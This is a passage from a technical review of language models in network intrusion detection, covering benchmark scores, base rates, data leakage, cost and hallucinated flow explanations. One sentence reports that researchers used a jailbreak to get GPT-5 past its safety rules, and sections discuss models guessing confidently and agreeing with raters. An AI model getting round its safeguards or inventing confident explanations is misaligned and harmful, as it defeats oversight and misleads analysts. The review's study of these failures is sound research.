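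These results are far better than those of untrained models on flow records, and better than those of GPT-4.1 in Tsegai and colleagues' triage test, where the model dismissed two in five attack alerts. Newer models and access to packets probably both contributed, but the tasks differ too much to separate their effects. SIABench may also be easier than real triage. TII-SSRC-23 stores benign and malicious traffic in separate captures, so a model could often answer correctly by checking whether the file contains any attack, without working out what caused the alert. The benchmark does not include a conventional classifier for comparison.

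Full investigations were much harder. In another part of the benchmark, the best model answered every question correctly in only eight of 25 simulated incidents. GPT-5 also triggered policy-violation errors. Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules) so that it would complete every scenario, but a SOC could not sensibly depend on such a prompt.

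In September 2026, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on flow records. It used 50,000 benign and 50,000 attack flows from each of the 2024 study's two datasets. On test flows from the training dataset, the two models tied. On flows from the other dataset, which a different institution recorded on a different network, XGBoost's F1 was 15 points higher, and RoBERTa wrongly flagged 78% of the benign traffic. But when the researchers altered attack flows to avoid detection, RoBERTa's F1 was about 17 points higher, and both models kept their false-positive rates below 1%.

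*Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, October 2026) is a small pilot that tested the newest commercial models with published scores. It compared GPT-5.6 Luna, a random forest, and JEV, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities and choices from a fixed list instead of text. All three had only one or two labelled examples per traffic category, and the test used 300 flows from NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a dataset from 1999.

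JEV reached a precision of 0.941, a recall of 0.790 and an F1 of 0.859. It caught 83.8% of the attacks whose type was missing from the examples, 1.5 times the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, which implies that Luna caught about 56%. JEV raised a fifteenth as many false alarms as the random forest, but a forest trained on one or two flows per category is a very weak baseline. The pilot's 5,400 decisions come from running the same 300 flows with different systems, examples and random seeds.

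There appear to be no published scores on this task for GPT-6, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The near-chance results from 2024 provide little evidence about how these models would perform, and the gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 suggests they would do well at triage with tools. Their advantage may be smaller on single flow records, because even a better model can't use content or permissions that the record leaves out.

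### What the scores mean on a real network

The base-rate problem affects how to read these scores, because many of the tests contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does. Suppose that a network produces one million flows, of which 1,000 belong to attacks. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate (the share of benign flows that it wrongly flags) would produce:

- 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 true alarms
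- 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 false alarms
- Precision = 950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%

Suppose researchers test the same detector on 5,000 attacks and 5,000 benign flows. It raises 4,750 true alarms and 50 false ones, for a precision of 99%. Its F1 is 0.97 on this balanced test but 0.16 on the network, because the network has 999 benign flows for every attack.

In general, if π is the share of flows that are attacks, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate:

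precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

A balanced test sets π to 0.5. Applying the formula to published error rates, with π at one in a thousand, gives these rough estimates:

| Detector and test | Recall | False-positive rate | True alarms per million flows | False alarms per million flows | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, CIC IoT 2023 | 96.7% | 1.7% | 967 | 17,000 | 5.4% |
| GPT-Neo, CIC IoT 2023 | 96.2% | 2.6% | 962 | 26,000 | 3.6% |
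| Qwen 2.5 7B, 200 UNSW-NB15 flows | 85.3% | 28.6% | 853 | 285,000 | 0.3% |

XGBoost and GPT-Neo differ by only 0.002 in F1, but GPT-Neo would raise about 9,000 more false alarms. These estimates are optimistic because they assume the error rates stay the same on a new network.

The false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real at 95% recall. Small tests can't show a rate that low. GPT-5 classified all 80 false alerts in one test correctly, but that result is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.7%. A test would need roughly 3,000 benign flows with no false alarms to support a rate below 0.1%.

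Attacks make up 4% and 12% of the two datasets in *A Three-Axis Stress Test*, which the researchers balanced so that a change in the mix of traffic would not look like a change in performance. They warn that the resulting precision is only useful for comparing models, and they report false-positive rates alongside it. Balanced tests remain common. For example, *SERA-IDS* (October 2026) evaluates small language models on 20,000 flows per dataset, with equal quotas for each class. Balanced tests work for comparing methods, provided that readers can also see the error rate for benign traffic.

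### How leakage and artificial traffic raise scores

Measured error rates can be too low, and adjusting for the share of attacks doesn't correct this. One common cause is data leakage, where a model gets information in training or testing that gives away the answers but would not be available or useful on a real network. For example, one download can create many similar flows. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the model can classify the test flows correctly by recognising the download.

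*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (November 2026) measures how much the way data is split can change a model's score. The paper covers sorting encrypted traffic into types, not detecting attacks, but researchers split data in the same ways for both tasks. On one dataset, a model scored a macro-F1 of 0.992 with the usual split. When the researchers kept all flows from each packet capture on the same side of the split, the same model and code scored 0.567. On a second dataset, a month of traffic from a major internet link, the choice of split made no significant difference. Using only the server name was enough to score 0.967 on that dataset because of how its creators had assigned the labels.

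*Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) adds that shared source addresses and multiple packets from the same flow can change scores substantially. To rule out leakage, readers therefore need to know which flows the researchers kept together, not just that a study used a random split or, like TrafficLLM, an 80/10/10 split.

Leakage can also come from a single field. In UNSW-NB15, different machines generated the attack and benign traffic. Linux usually starts the time-to-live counter at 64 and Windows at 128, so the value on arrival depends on which machine sent the packet and how far away it was. A classifier can learn that one value means "attack", a rule that works in this dataset but fails elsewhere.

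In *A Three-Axis Stress Test*, the researchers removed suspicious fields in stages and tested a conventional classifier on both networks:

| Fields removed | F1 on the same dataset | F1 on the other dataset | Attacks missed on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to live | 0.997 | 0.049 | 97% |
| Also packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.028 | 99% |
| Also server TCP flags and TCP window sizes | 0.997 | 0.812 | 13% |

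The score on the same dataset didn't predict how well a classifier would work on the other network. Two classifiers had almost identical scores, but one missed nearly every attack on the other network while the second caught most of them. Removing some of the suspicious fields made results slightly worse, so checking for one known leak isn't enough.

In their comparison, Rehman and colleagues gave time-to-live values to all their models. XGBoost could learn from the labelled training file which values went with attacks in this dataset, but a language model that had not been trained on that file had no way to know. Leakage may therefore account for part of the gap between them.

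Laboratory attacks can also be unrealistically easy to recognise. In the CIC IoT 2023 files that Mehavilla and colleagues selected, all the Mirai traffic used the UDP protocol, 99.8% of its flows got no reply, and more than 99.8% had no recognised service. A short rule could find almost all of it. Attack flows also outnumbered benign ones by about 62 to 1 before the researchers balanced the classes, whereas benign flows outnumber attacks on a normal network. An attacker who moves slowly and uses ordinary services would leave very different records.

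### Speed and cost

Language models are also much slower than conventional classifiers. These figures convert published speeds into the time needed for one million flows, assuming one machine and no change in speed. The hardware differs between studies, so only large differences are meaningful:

| Model | Main hardware | Flows per second | Time for one million flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Server processor | 1,580,000 | 0.6 seconds |
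| Random forest (2024 study) | Desktop with an RTX 3090 graphics card | 490,000 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-Neo 125M | RTX 2060 graphics card | 158 | 1.8 hours |
| Llama 3 8B | RTX 3090 graphics card | 71 | 3.9 hours |
| TrafficLLM | A100 data-centre card | 5 | 2.3 days |

A network that produces 1,000 flows per second would need seven copies of GPT-Neo's setup or 200 of TrafficLLM's, while XGBoost would need a small fraction of one server. XGBoost also takes 0.25 megabytes of disk space, compared with about 15 gigabytes for the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B in the same study.

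Prompting a larger model, without training it, can take even longer. Severo and colleagues cite measurements of 0.8 to 4 seconds per flow. At that rate, a million flows sent one at a time would take 9 to 46 days. Sending many requests at once takes less time but doesn't reduce the cost, because commercial providers charge for each token. JEV, which doesn't write text, was nearly five times as fast as GPT-5.6 Luna and cost about a quarter as much, but those gains are far too small to close a gap of several thousand times.

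A language model's processing time is much easier to justify if a conventional detector screens the traffic first, as Rehman and colleagues suggest. In the earlier example, the detector reduces a million flows to 10,940 alarms, which a model as slow as TrafficLLM could process in about 36 minutes. If a language model then had 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on those alarms, it would keep about 902 of the 950 real attacks and 100 of the 9,990 false alarms. Precision would rise from 8.7% to about 90%, but the combined system would miss 48 more attacks than the detector alone.

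That calculation assumes the two systems make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. The false alarms that reach the language model are the benign flows that most resemble attacks, so its false-positive rate on them will probably be higher than on ordinary traffic. The model would do better if it could look up information the detector lacked, such as the packets or the organisation's list of approved scanners.

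## What false claims do models make about traffic, and why do they sound sure?

When a record lacks information that an explanation needs, a model may invent it or read too much into the fields that are present. Some of the best-documented examples come from two studies by a group at the University of Queensland. *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* examines Llama 3 8B's explanations of flows that the model had classified correctly and incorrectly. For eX-NIDS, Houssel and colleagues had two experts check how GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B explained 50 malicious flows. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may make some of the mistakes less often.

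### Kinds of false claim

| Kind of error | What the model claimed | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Value not in the record | TTL values of 254 and 255 are suspiciously high | The record did not contain these values |
| Misread field | A field for packets of 256 to 512 bytes suggests an attempt to avoid inspection | The field is a routine count that every record includes |
| Wrong protocol | Protocol 139 is NetBIOS, an old Windows networking system | It is the Host Identity Protocol |
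| Wrong location | A DNS lookup went from China to the United States | The source address is Japanese and the destination belongs to an Australian university |
| Ordinary feature called suspicious | Legitimate traffic rarely uses source port 54611 | Computers routinely choose temporary ports in this range |
| Wrong conversion | 4,294,964 milliseconds is 43 minutes | It is about 71.6 minutes |
| Unsupported attack story | A short web request may be data theft | Nothing in the record points to theft |

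Houssel and colleagues use three broader classes: values that differ from the prompt, inconsistent references to features, and misinterpreted values. A finer division helps because different errors require different evidence to detect. A reader can check the record and see that it has no TTL of 254, but rejecting the claim about port 54611 also requires knowing how computers choose ports.

The NetBIOS mistake shows that a model can copy a number correctly and still misinterpret it. The protocol field identifies the protocol that carries the traffic, such as 6 for TCP or 17 for UDP. Ports are numbered separately, and port 139 does belong to NetBIOS. In the same explanation, Llama 3 treated port 0 as a sign of malicious activity. But some protocols, including ICMP, which ping uses, have no ports, and flow records often list their port as 0.

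The address whose location the model got wrong is registered in Japan, but the packets probably didn't come from there either. Luay, Layeghy and colleagues (2025) note in *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that an Australian laboratory created the UNSW-NB15 traffic with a commercial traffic generator. An address lookup would have corrected the model's statement about the address without revealing where the machine was.

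### A 47-millisecond web request explained as data theft

Houssel and colleagues print one flow in full, along with GPT-4's explanation. These are the most important fields, with meanings from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2*:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Source address and port | 18.219.193.20, 57050 | The machine that opened the connection |
| Destination address and port | 172.31.69.25, 80 | A web server |
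| IN_BYTES, OUT_BYTES | 1,247 and 2,406 | Bytes sent to the server and back |
| IN_PKTS, OUT_PKTS | 11 and 10 | Packets sent to the server and back |
| TCP_FLAGS | 27 | All TCP flags that appeared during the flow |
| FLOW_DURATION_MILLISECONDS | 4,294,920 | Duration of the flow |
| DURATION_IN, DURATION_OUT | 47 and 47 | Duration of each direction, in milliseconds |
| Average throughput | 200,000 and 400,000 | Bits per second in each direction |

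GPT-4 listed eight suspicious features. It concluded that the flow could be part of an intrusion, possibly involving exfiltration (copying stolen data out of a network) or command and control (malware exchanging messages with its operator).

One of the eight was the flag value. GPT-4 decoded 27 as SYN, FIN and ACK, called the combination unusual, and suggested an attempt to get past a firewall or a SYN flood, an attack that opens many connections without completing them. Flags are markers in a packet's header, and each has a fixed value: FIN is 1, SYN is 2, RST is 4, PSH is 8 and ACK is 16. So:

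27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1 = ACK + PSH + SYN + FIN

GPT-4 left out PSH, but SYN, ACK and FIN alone would total 19, not 27. Its larger mistake was to treat the flags as if they had appeared in one packet, when the field accumulates flags over the whole flow. SYN opens a connection, ACK confirms receipt, PSH asks the receiver to pass data on promptly and FIN closes the connection. A normal, completed web request produces a value of 27. A single packet with both SYN and FIN would be strange, but this field can't show whether there was one.

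GPT-4 also cited the duration as a common sign of exfiltration or command and control. 4,294,920 milliseconds is 71.6 minutes, but the other fields fit a much shorter flow:

- To the server: 1,247 × 8 / 0.047 = about 212,000 bits per second
- Back: 2,406 × 8 / 0.047 = about 410,000 bits per second

These results are close to the recorded 200,000 and 400,000, which look rounded. Over 71.6 minutes, the same bytes would average 2.3 and 4.5 bits per second. A flow that ran at 200,000 bits per second for that long would have carried about 107 million bytes to the server. GPT-4 cited the long duration and the "high throughput" as two separate signs of theft, but a flow with so few bytes can't have had both.

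The 71 minutes most likely comes from a software fault. A 32-bit counter of microseconds can't store a negative number, so if a program calculates a duration of −47 milliseconds, perhaps by subtracting the times in the wrong order, the result wraps round to just below the counter's maximum. The counter has 2³² possible values, and 2³² microseconds is 4,294,967.296 milliseconds. Subtracting 47 leaves 4,294,920.296, which matches the recorded duration once the software drops the fraction.

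This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Houssel and colleagues treat the 71 minutes as real. But the 4,294,964 milliseconds in their conversion example fits the same pattern, because it is 3 milliseconds below the maximum. Luay and colleagues also report that nProbe, the program their group uses to produce these records, exports flows at intervals of no more than two minutes by default.

Similar faults are known in other systems. The equipment maker Juniper documents a setting that corrects NetFlow times after a 32-bit counter wraps. Leinen (2013), writing in *Sup2T / EARL8 Netflow oddities* on a mailing list for network operators, confirmed a colleague's report of flows that ended before they began. Trevor (2005) described on Cisco's support forum flows that apparently lasted 4,294,967 seconds (2³² milliseconds, or about 50 days). None of these reports concerns nProbe or this dataset,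 so they show only that flow software can produce such errors.

GPT-4's other reasons were no stronger. It cited port 57050, which is an ordinary temporary port. It said that few packets had carried a lot of data, but the packets averaged only 113 bytes in one direction and 241 in the other. It called the largest packet, at 987 bytes, "quite large", although Ethernet networks usually allow packets of up to 1,500 bytes. It was right that attackers use port 80 to blend in with web traffic, but ordinary unencrypted web traffic uses that port too.

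The record probably comes from a denial-of-service attack on 16 February 2018 that used a tool called Hulk. The dataset's documentation, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, lists the source address only once in its schedule, as the attacker in that attack on 172.31.69.25. Hulk tries to overwhelm a web server with requests, and a brief, complete request to port 80 fits that well. The whole attack lasted 34 minutes, less than half the supposed length of this one connection. The printed record has no timestamp, so the match is based on the addresses and the port.

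The traffic is a poor match for exfiltration or command and control. The server returned only 2,406 bytes, including packet headers, and the outside machine opened the connection, whereas malware usually contacts its operator from inside the network.

When Houssel and colleagues added field definitions, address information and earlier connections to the prompt, GPT-4 changed its leading explanation to reconnaissance or unauthorised access. It repeated the 71-minute figure and still called the flags unusual. Its first answer had treated large packets as suspicious because they could deliver an attack, but now it treated the 17 small packets as suspicious because they could be part of a scan. If the model counts both large and small packets as evidence of an attack, packet size doesn't help it distinguish attacks from benign traffic.

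The second answer also cited the source address's reputation for guessing SSH passwords. The schedule lists a different address for the SSH attack. Both addresses were on Amazon's cloud, which reassigns addresses between customers, so the reputation may have come from another customer's activity. The claim may be true of the address but irrelevant to this flow.

### Why training encourages guesses

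When a record doesn't show why a flow is malicious, a model could write that, but models often guess instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a general explanation for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. As an example, they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

The problem begins with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. The model can learn spelling and grammar from recurring patterns, but a birthday follows no pattern, so the model can only know it from having seen it. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the training data contains no errors.

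Their more general result compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. The model accepts a statement if it assigns it a high enough probability. Under the paper's assumptions:

share of generated statements that are wrong ≳ 2 × share of test statements misjudged

The full version subtracts two terms, which are small if wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match the training data well. If a model can't tell true statements of a certain kind from false ones, it misjudges about half of them, and nearly everything it generates of that kind will be wrong.

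Traffic facts probably vary in the same way. Many web pages mention that DNS uses port 53, and Llama 3 recognised DNS traffic correctly. Far fewer mention who owns a particular address or what protocol 139 is. This would explain why the model replaced a rare fact about protocol 139 with a more common one, although neither Queensland study tested the idea.

Later training removes many of these errors, but common ways of grading models work against it. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L points from a guess, so guessing pays if:

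p > L / (1 + L)

Most popular tests set L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. With L at 1, a model should guess only when it is more than 50% confident, and with L at 3, only when it is more than 75% confident. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

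Results that OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives for SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, illustrate the problem:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, despite giving nearly three times as many wrong answers. Attack detection tests often create the same incentive to guess. When a test accepts only "attack" or "benign", a model gains nothing by reporting that a record contains too little information to classify.

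Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can also learn to sound sure whether or not it is right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on such ratings may therefore agree with an analyst whose question already assumes an attack.

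Researchers disagree about how far hallucination can be reduced. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a mathematical argument that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination mainly to incentives. The disagreement matters less for a SOC than it might seem, because a model doesn't have to answer every question if it can pass some to a person.

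Some of the newest models guess much less. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right, so it measures how often a model guesses when it should decline. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, at 68%. These results suggest that current models would invent fewer countries and protocols, but the benchmark tests recall of facts, not interpretation of traffic records.

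### Numbers, leading instructions and thin records

Several of the errors involve numbers. Llama 3 70B sometimes converted milliseconds to seconds incorrectly, even when the prompt explained the fields. Llama 3 8B couldn't give a coherent answer about the units in flow records or tell whether a deliberately malformed record was valid. Kalai and colleagues treat counting errors as a separate problem from missing facts. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt and has only one D.

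Better arithmetic alone wouldn't have fixed GPT-4's explanation. In its second answer, it correctly converted the duration to 71 minutes but didn't compare that figure with the 47 milliseconds, the byte counts or the throughput. *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* describes the same problem in Llama 3, which treated each odd-looking feature as a separate clue instead of considering them together.

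The wording of the request probably made matters worse. The eX-NIDS prompt presented the flow as malicious and asked for "an explanation detailing why", with specific values as support. It offered no way to answer that the values looked normal. The easiest way to follow such an instruction is to find something suspicious in every field, and GPT-4's list reads as though it did this.

*Strengthening Human-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Integrity in LLMs* (Zhou, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) also warns that poorly constrained prompts can produce inflated threat assessments and unsupported attribution. But the eX-NIDS experiment can't show how much of the problem came from the prompt's wording, because Houssel and colleagues tested only malicious flows and didn't compare their instruction with a neutral one. A useful test would give a model benign flows with the same instruction and count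 how many attacks it falsely reports.

Even with a neutral instruction, a single record may not show why the detector flagged the flow. A flood is an attack because of the number of requests, but one request from a flood can look the same as one from an ordinary visitor, and the record has no field for how many others arrived in the same minute. For the Hulk flow, the best answer from that record alone would have been that it described a short, completed web request and that the detector's reason must not be in the record. The prompt with earlier connections contained some evidence of repetition, but GPT-4 interpreted it as reconnaissance.

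Probability theory shows why a long list of weak clues doesn't help. For each feature:

odds of an attack afterwards = odds beforehand × (frequency of the feature in attacks / frequency in benign traffic)

If a temporary source port is equally common in attacks and benign traffic, the ratio of the two frequencies is 1 and the odds of an attack don't change. Eight such ratios still multiply to 1. But a reader may find eight reasons more convincing than one, especially when each includes an exact value from the record.

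### Why a correct label can come with a false reason

In eX-NIDS, the prompt supplied the correct label, so GPT-4's explanation could be entirely wrong without affecting it. A model that chooses the label itself can also give a false explanation for a correct label. Llama 3 8B correctly classified the DNS lookup as benign but placed both addresses in the wrong countries. It also correctly classified the "protocol 139" flow as malicious, but its reasons included false claims about NetBIOS and port 0.

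One cause is that labels are much easier to guess than explanations. A random guess between attack and benign is right half the time, and a random guess among the 14 attack labels in the eX-NIDS dataset is right about 7% of the time. An explanation makes several claims, and all of them have to be true. If each of eight claims had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole explanation would be right only 43% of the time.

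The model's stated reason may also have little to do with how it reached its label. A model can label traffic as an attack based on a combination of values that usually accompanies attacks, then write a familiar explanation that played no part in the choice. Readers can't tell whether this happened from the explanation or from an accuracy score.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 used the record's values properly in 96% of its explanations, but only 40% of the explanations were entirely correct. These scores may be too high, because Houssel and colleagues accepted 71 minutes as the correct reading of a duration that was probably an error.

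A false reason can cause trouble later even if the first label was right. If an analyst turned "port 0 means malicious" into a rule, it would flag harmless pings. A rule against long web connections would not stop Hulk's short requests, but it could interrupt people downloading large files.

### Why confidence is weak evidence

A model can express confidence in words or as a number. In its first answer, GPT-4 used cautious phrases such as "could indicate" for each feature, but then treated the eight possibilities together as evidence of an intrusion. In its second answer, it wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" malicious activity. The added address history may have justified more suspicion, but GPT-4 also counted the impossible duration and the ordinary flags as evidence.

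A model's confidence score can't be relied on until someone checks its calibration. Tsegai and colleagues address part of this problem in the prompt for their final decision-maker, a model that reads an investigator's classification and a reviewer's challenge. They instruct it to base its confidence on the evidence, not on how persuasive the arguments were, and to give a value from 0.5 to 0.7 if the evidence is thin. The rule is sensible, but a score of 0.6 then partly reflects the scale set in the prompt.

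Research is mixed on how well models estimate their own chance of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Traffic explanations are harder to score than such questions because one confidence value may have to cover a correct port number, a wrong country and a speculative motive. A team would at least need to ask the model for its confidence in each claim separately and check those values against known cases.

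### What a false attribution costs

The label determines whether the SOC acts, and the stated cause affects what it does. For a web flood, the team might limit requests, add server capacity or ask its internet provider to filter traffic. If it suspected exfiltration, it would search for stolen data and perhaps warn customers. If it suspected command and control, it might disconnect the server to look for malware. In the Hulk case, disconnecting the server would take the website offline, as the attacker intended.

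If a model invents a location for an IP address and a team blocks that whole country, the block will shut out legitimate users there, while the real source can continue. Blocking an ordinary port or protocol because the model labels it suspicious can have the same effect.

A plausible wrong answer can also end an investigation too early. An analyst who believes a flow came from a password-guessing machine may check the login records, find no successful login and close the case. Without the wrong answer, they might have counted the web requests and found the flood. The wrong explanation can also end up in the incident report, where later readers may take it as established.

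*DeepFaith* (2026) cites research in which fully automatic incident summaries often omitted key details and introduced factual errors, while summaries produced with human involvement were more reliable. Neither Queensland study measured how such mistakes affect a SOC's response, and Houssel and colleagues recommend trials with network operators to find out. Such a trial would need to include false explanations attached to correct labels, because analysts have the least reason to recheck those.

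## Does making the model reason in steps or review itself reduce errors?

Asking a model to reason in steps tends to improve its explanations more than its labels. Asking it to review its own answer can make the labels worse. In the most detailed comparison on alert triage, of the decisions that two self-review methods changed, five in six were originally correct.

### A staged prompt, worked on one log

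A staged prompt divides the analysis into named steps, and the model has to write something for each one before it moves on. This intermediate reasoning is a chain of thought. Take this invented log from a storage device called nas-2:

```
00:00:00 nas-2 auth  Password expired for svc-backup
02:00:03 nas-2 auth  Login failed for svc-backup from bkp-01
02:05:03 nas-2 auth  Login failed for svc-backup from bkp-01
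02:10:03 nas-2 auth  Login failed for svc-backup from bkp-01
02:15:03 nas-2 auth  Login failed for svc-backup from bkp-01
02:20:03 nas-2 auth  Login failed for svc-backup from bkp-01
02:25:03 nas-2 auth  Login failed for svc-backup from bkp-01
```

The machine bkp-01 is the company's backup server, which logs in as svc-backup every night to copy files. Nobody renewed the password, so the logins failed. A staged prompt for this log could be:

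```
1. OBSERVATIONS  List what the log records. Add nothing.
2. EVIDENCE      Quote each relevant field and state what it supports.
3. ALTERNATIVES  Give the most likely harmless explanation and
                 test it against the log.
4. CONCLUSION    Attack, benign or insufficient evidence.
5. CONFIDENCE    A number from 0 to 1, and any missing information
                 that could change the answer.
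6. FINAL CHECK   Compare every claim above with the log and correct
                 any that it does not support.
```

Here are two ways the analysis could go:

| Step | Sound analysis | Analysis with an early mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Six failed logins to one account from bkp-01, exactly five minutes apart, after the password expired | Six failed logins with six different passwords |
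| Evidence | The even spacing suggests a program, and the expiry explains the failures | Trying many passwords suggests password guessing |
| Alternatives | A backup job is retrying with an expired password, which fits every line | A backup job would reuse one password, so this is not a backup job |
| Conclusion | Benign | Attack |
| Confidence | 0.8; the backup schedule could confirm it | 0.95 |
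| Final check | Every value appears in the log | The conclusion follows from the observations |

The step of considering alternative explanations helps most in the sound analysis. Repeated failed logins are a familiar sign of password guessing, so a model could easily label them an attack without looking further. Looking for a harmless explanation can lead it to connect the failures with the expiry two hours earlier.

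In the other analysis, the same step makes things worse. The log doesn't record which passwords bkp-01 tried, but once the model has written that there were six passwords, it treats this as a fact and uses it to reject the correct explanation. The final check then compares the conclusion with the model's own observations instead of the log. The prompt includes an instruction to use the log, but nothing ensures that the model follows it.

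Even the sound analysis doesn't prove that the logins were harmless, because an intruder who controlled bkp-01 could produce the same log lines. The confidence step therefore also requires the model to state what information is missing. An analyst could then check the backup schedule, or renew the password and see whether the failures stop.

The triage prompt in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* includes a warning that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, with examples such as nightly backups, travel and engineers using emergency access during an incident. The model must also list the IDs of the events it relied on, and it can choose "needs_review" instead of "malicious" or "benign". The examples should help with the cases they name, but they could also make the model too likely to dismiss an intruder who is active during the backup window.

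### Better explanations, similar labels

Zhou and colleagues (April 2026) tested a more elaborate version of this idea, with 16 prompt controls. Those that apply to the whole task give the model the role of a security analyst, restrict it to the supplied data, forbid unstated assumptions, limit the depth of its reasoning and fix the order as observation, evidence, conclusion. Others require the model to cite field values, explain why a value is abnormal or match the traffic to a known type of attack. The list also includes a confidence instruction and a final check. None of the controls calls for a harmless explanation.

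The test used 400 records from a public dataset of normal traffic and distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target from many machines. Each record had 23 columns. Two researchers scored the explanations on several qualities, including faithfulness, which means adding no unsupported claims. These are some of the results for prompts that the researchers wrote by hand:

| Model | Accuracy without → with the controls | Faithfulness without → with the controls |
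|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 79.8% → 82.0% | 1.04 → 1.30 |
| Gemma 27B | 84.6% → 85.8% | 1.24 → 1.40 |
| Llama 70B | 89.5% → 90.9% | 1.48 → 1.62 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 91.0% → 92.0% | 1.52 → 1.64 |

Accuracy rose by about 1–5% across all the models. Reasoning scores rose by up to about 40% in small models and by 8–12% in models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. These are relative increases, which look larger when the starting score is low. The faithfulness score of the smallest model, Gemma 2B, rose by 46%, from 0.70 to 1.02.

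The accuracy gains are small for a test of 400 records. ChatGPT-5.1's gain of one percentage point amounts to four records. Even if the controls had corrected four answers and spoiled none, an exact statistical test would give a p-value of 0.125, which is weak evidence of a real improvement. The rise in accuracy across every model is stronger evidence, although all of them were tested on the same records. The published values may be averages, because a single pass over 400 records cannot produce the reported accuracy of 84.6%. With 338 correct answers the accuracy would be 84.5%, and with 339 it would be 84.75%.

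The reasoning scores have a more serious problem, because the two raters also helped write the prompts. Their shared expectations could have made both of them too generous, even though they agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.82 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also scored whether an answer followed the order of observation, evidence and conclusion. The controls tell the model to use that order, so part of the improvement comes from the model following that instruction.

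Zhou and colleagues also removed groups of controls to see which mattered. Without the evidence requirements, the scores for evidence and faithfulness fell the most. Without the limits on scope, models made more unsupported assumptions about the numbers. Removing the controls on structure mainly affected how the explanation was organised, so an explanation can get worse while the accuracy score stays stable.

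Steps can also do serious damage in small models. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Device LLM Reasoning*, gave four models 500 flows from each of six classes: five kinds of flood and benign traffic. One prompt included three reasoning steps, which covered packet size and rate, then protocol, then TCP flags. Other prompts added one or three solved examples, which software chose for their similarity to the flow under test. The scores are macro-F1:

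| Model | Plain prompt | Reasoning steps | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Adding reasoning steps to the prompt helped both Llama models and hurt both Gemma models. Pan and colleagues found that the written reasoning often ignored the protocol field or misread numbers, but these errors may not explain the whole drop in the Gemma models' scores. The published scores imply that Gemma 3 4B classified under 3% of the flows correctly with this prompt, while random guessing among the six classes would get 17% right, so many of its answers probably contained no usable label. The instructions, as Pan and colleagues describe them, also allowed only the five flood names as answers, which could explain why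 no model scored above 0.17 on benign traffic with this prompt.

The solved examples worked much better, but they also gave the model more help. If the most similar known flow is a UDP flood, the model can often be right just by copying that label. A fair comparison would include a simple program that only copies the label of the most similar flow.

### Training a model to reason

A model can also be trained to reason about alerts. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, an open model, at the security company CrowdStrike. They rewarded the model when its reasoning ended in the correct label. The alerts were real and labelled by analysts, but they came from Windows computers, not network flows. On 42,686 later alerts, the trained model's accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 66.1% for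 the same model with only an optimised prompt.

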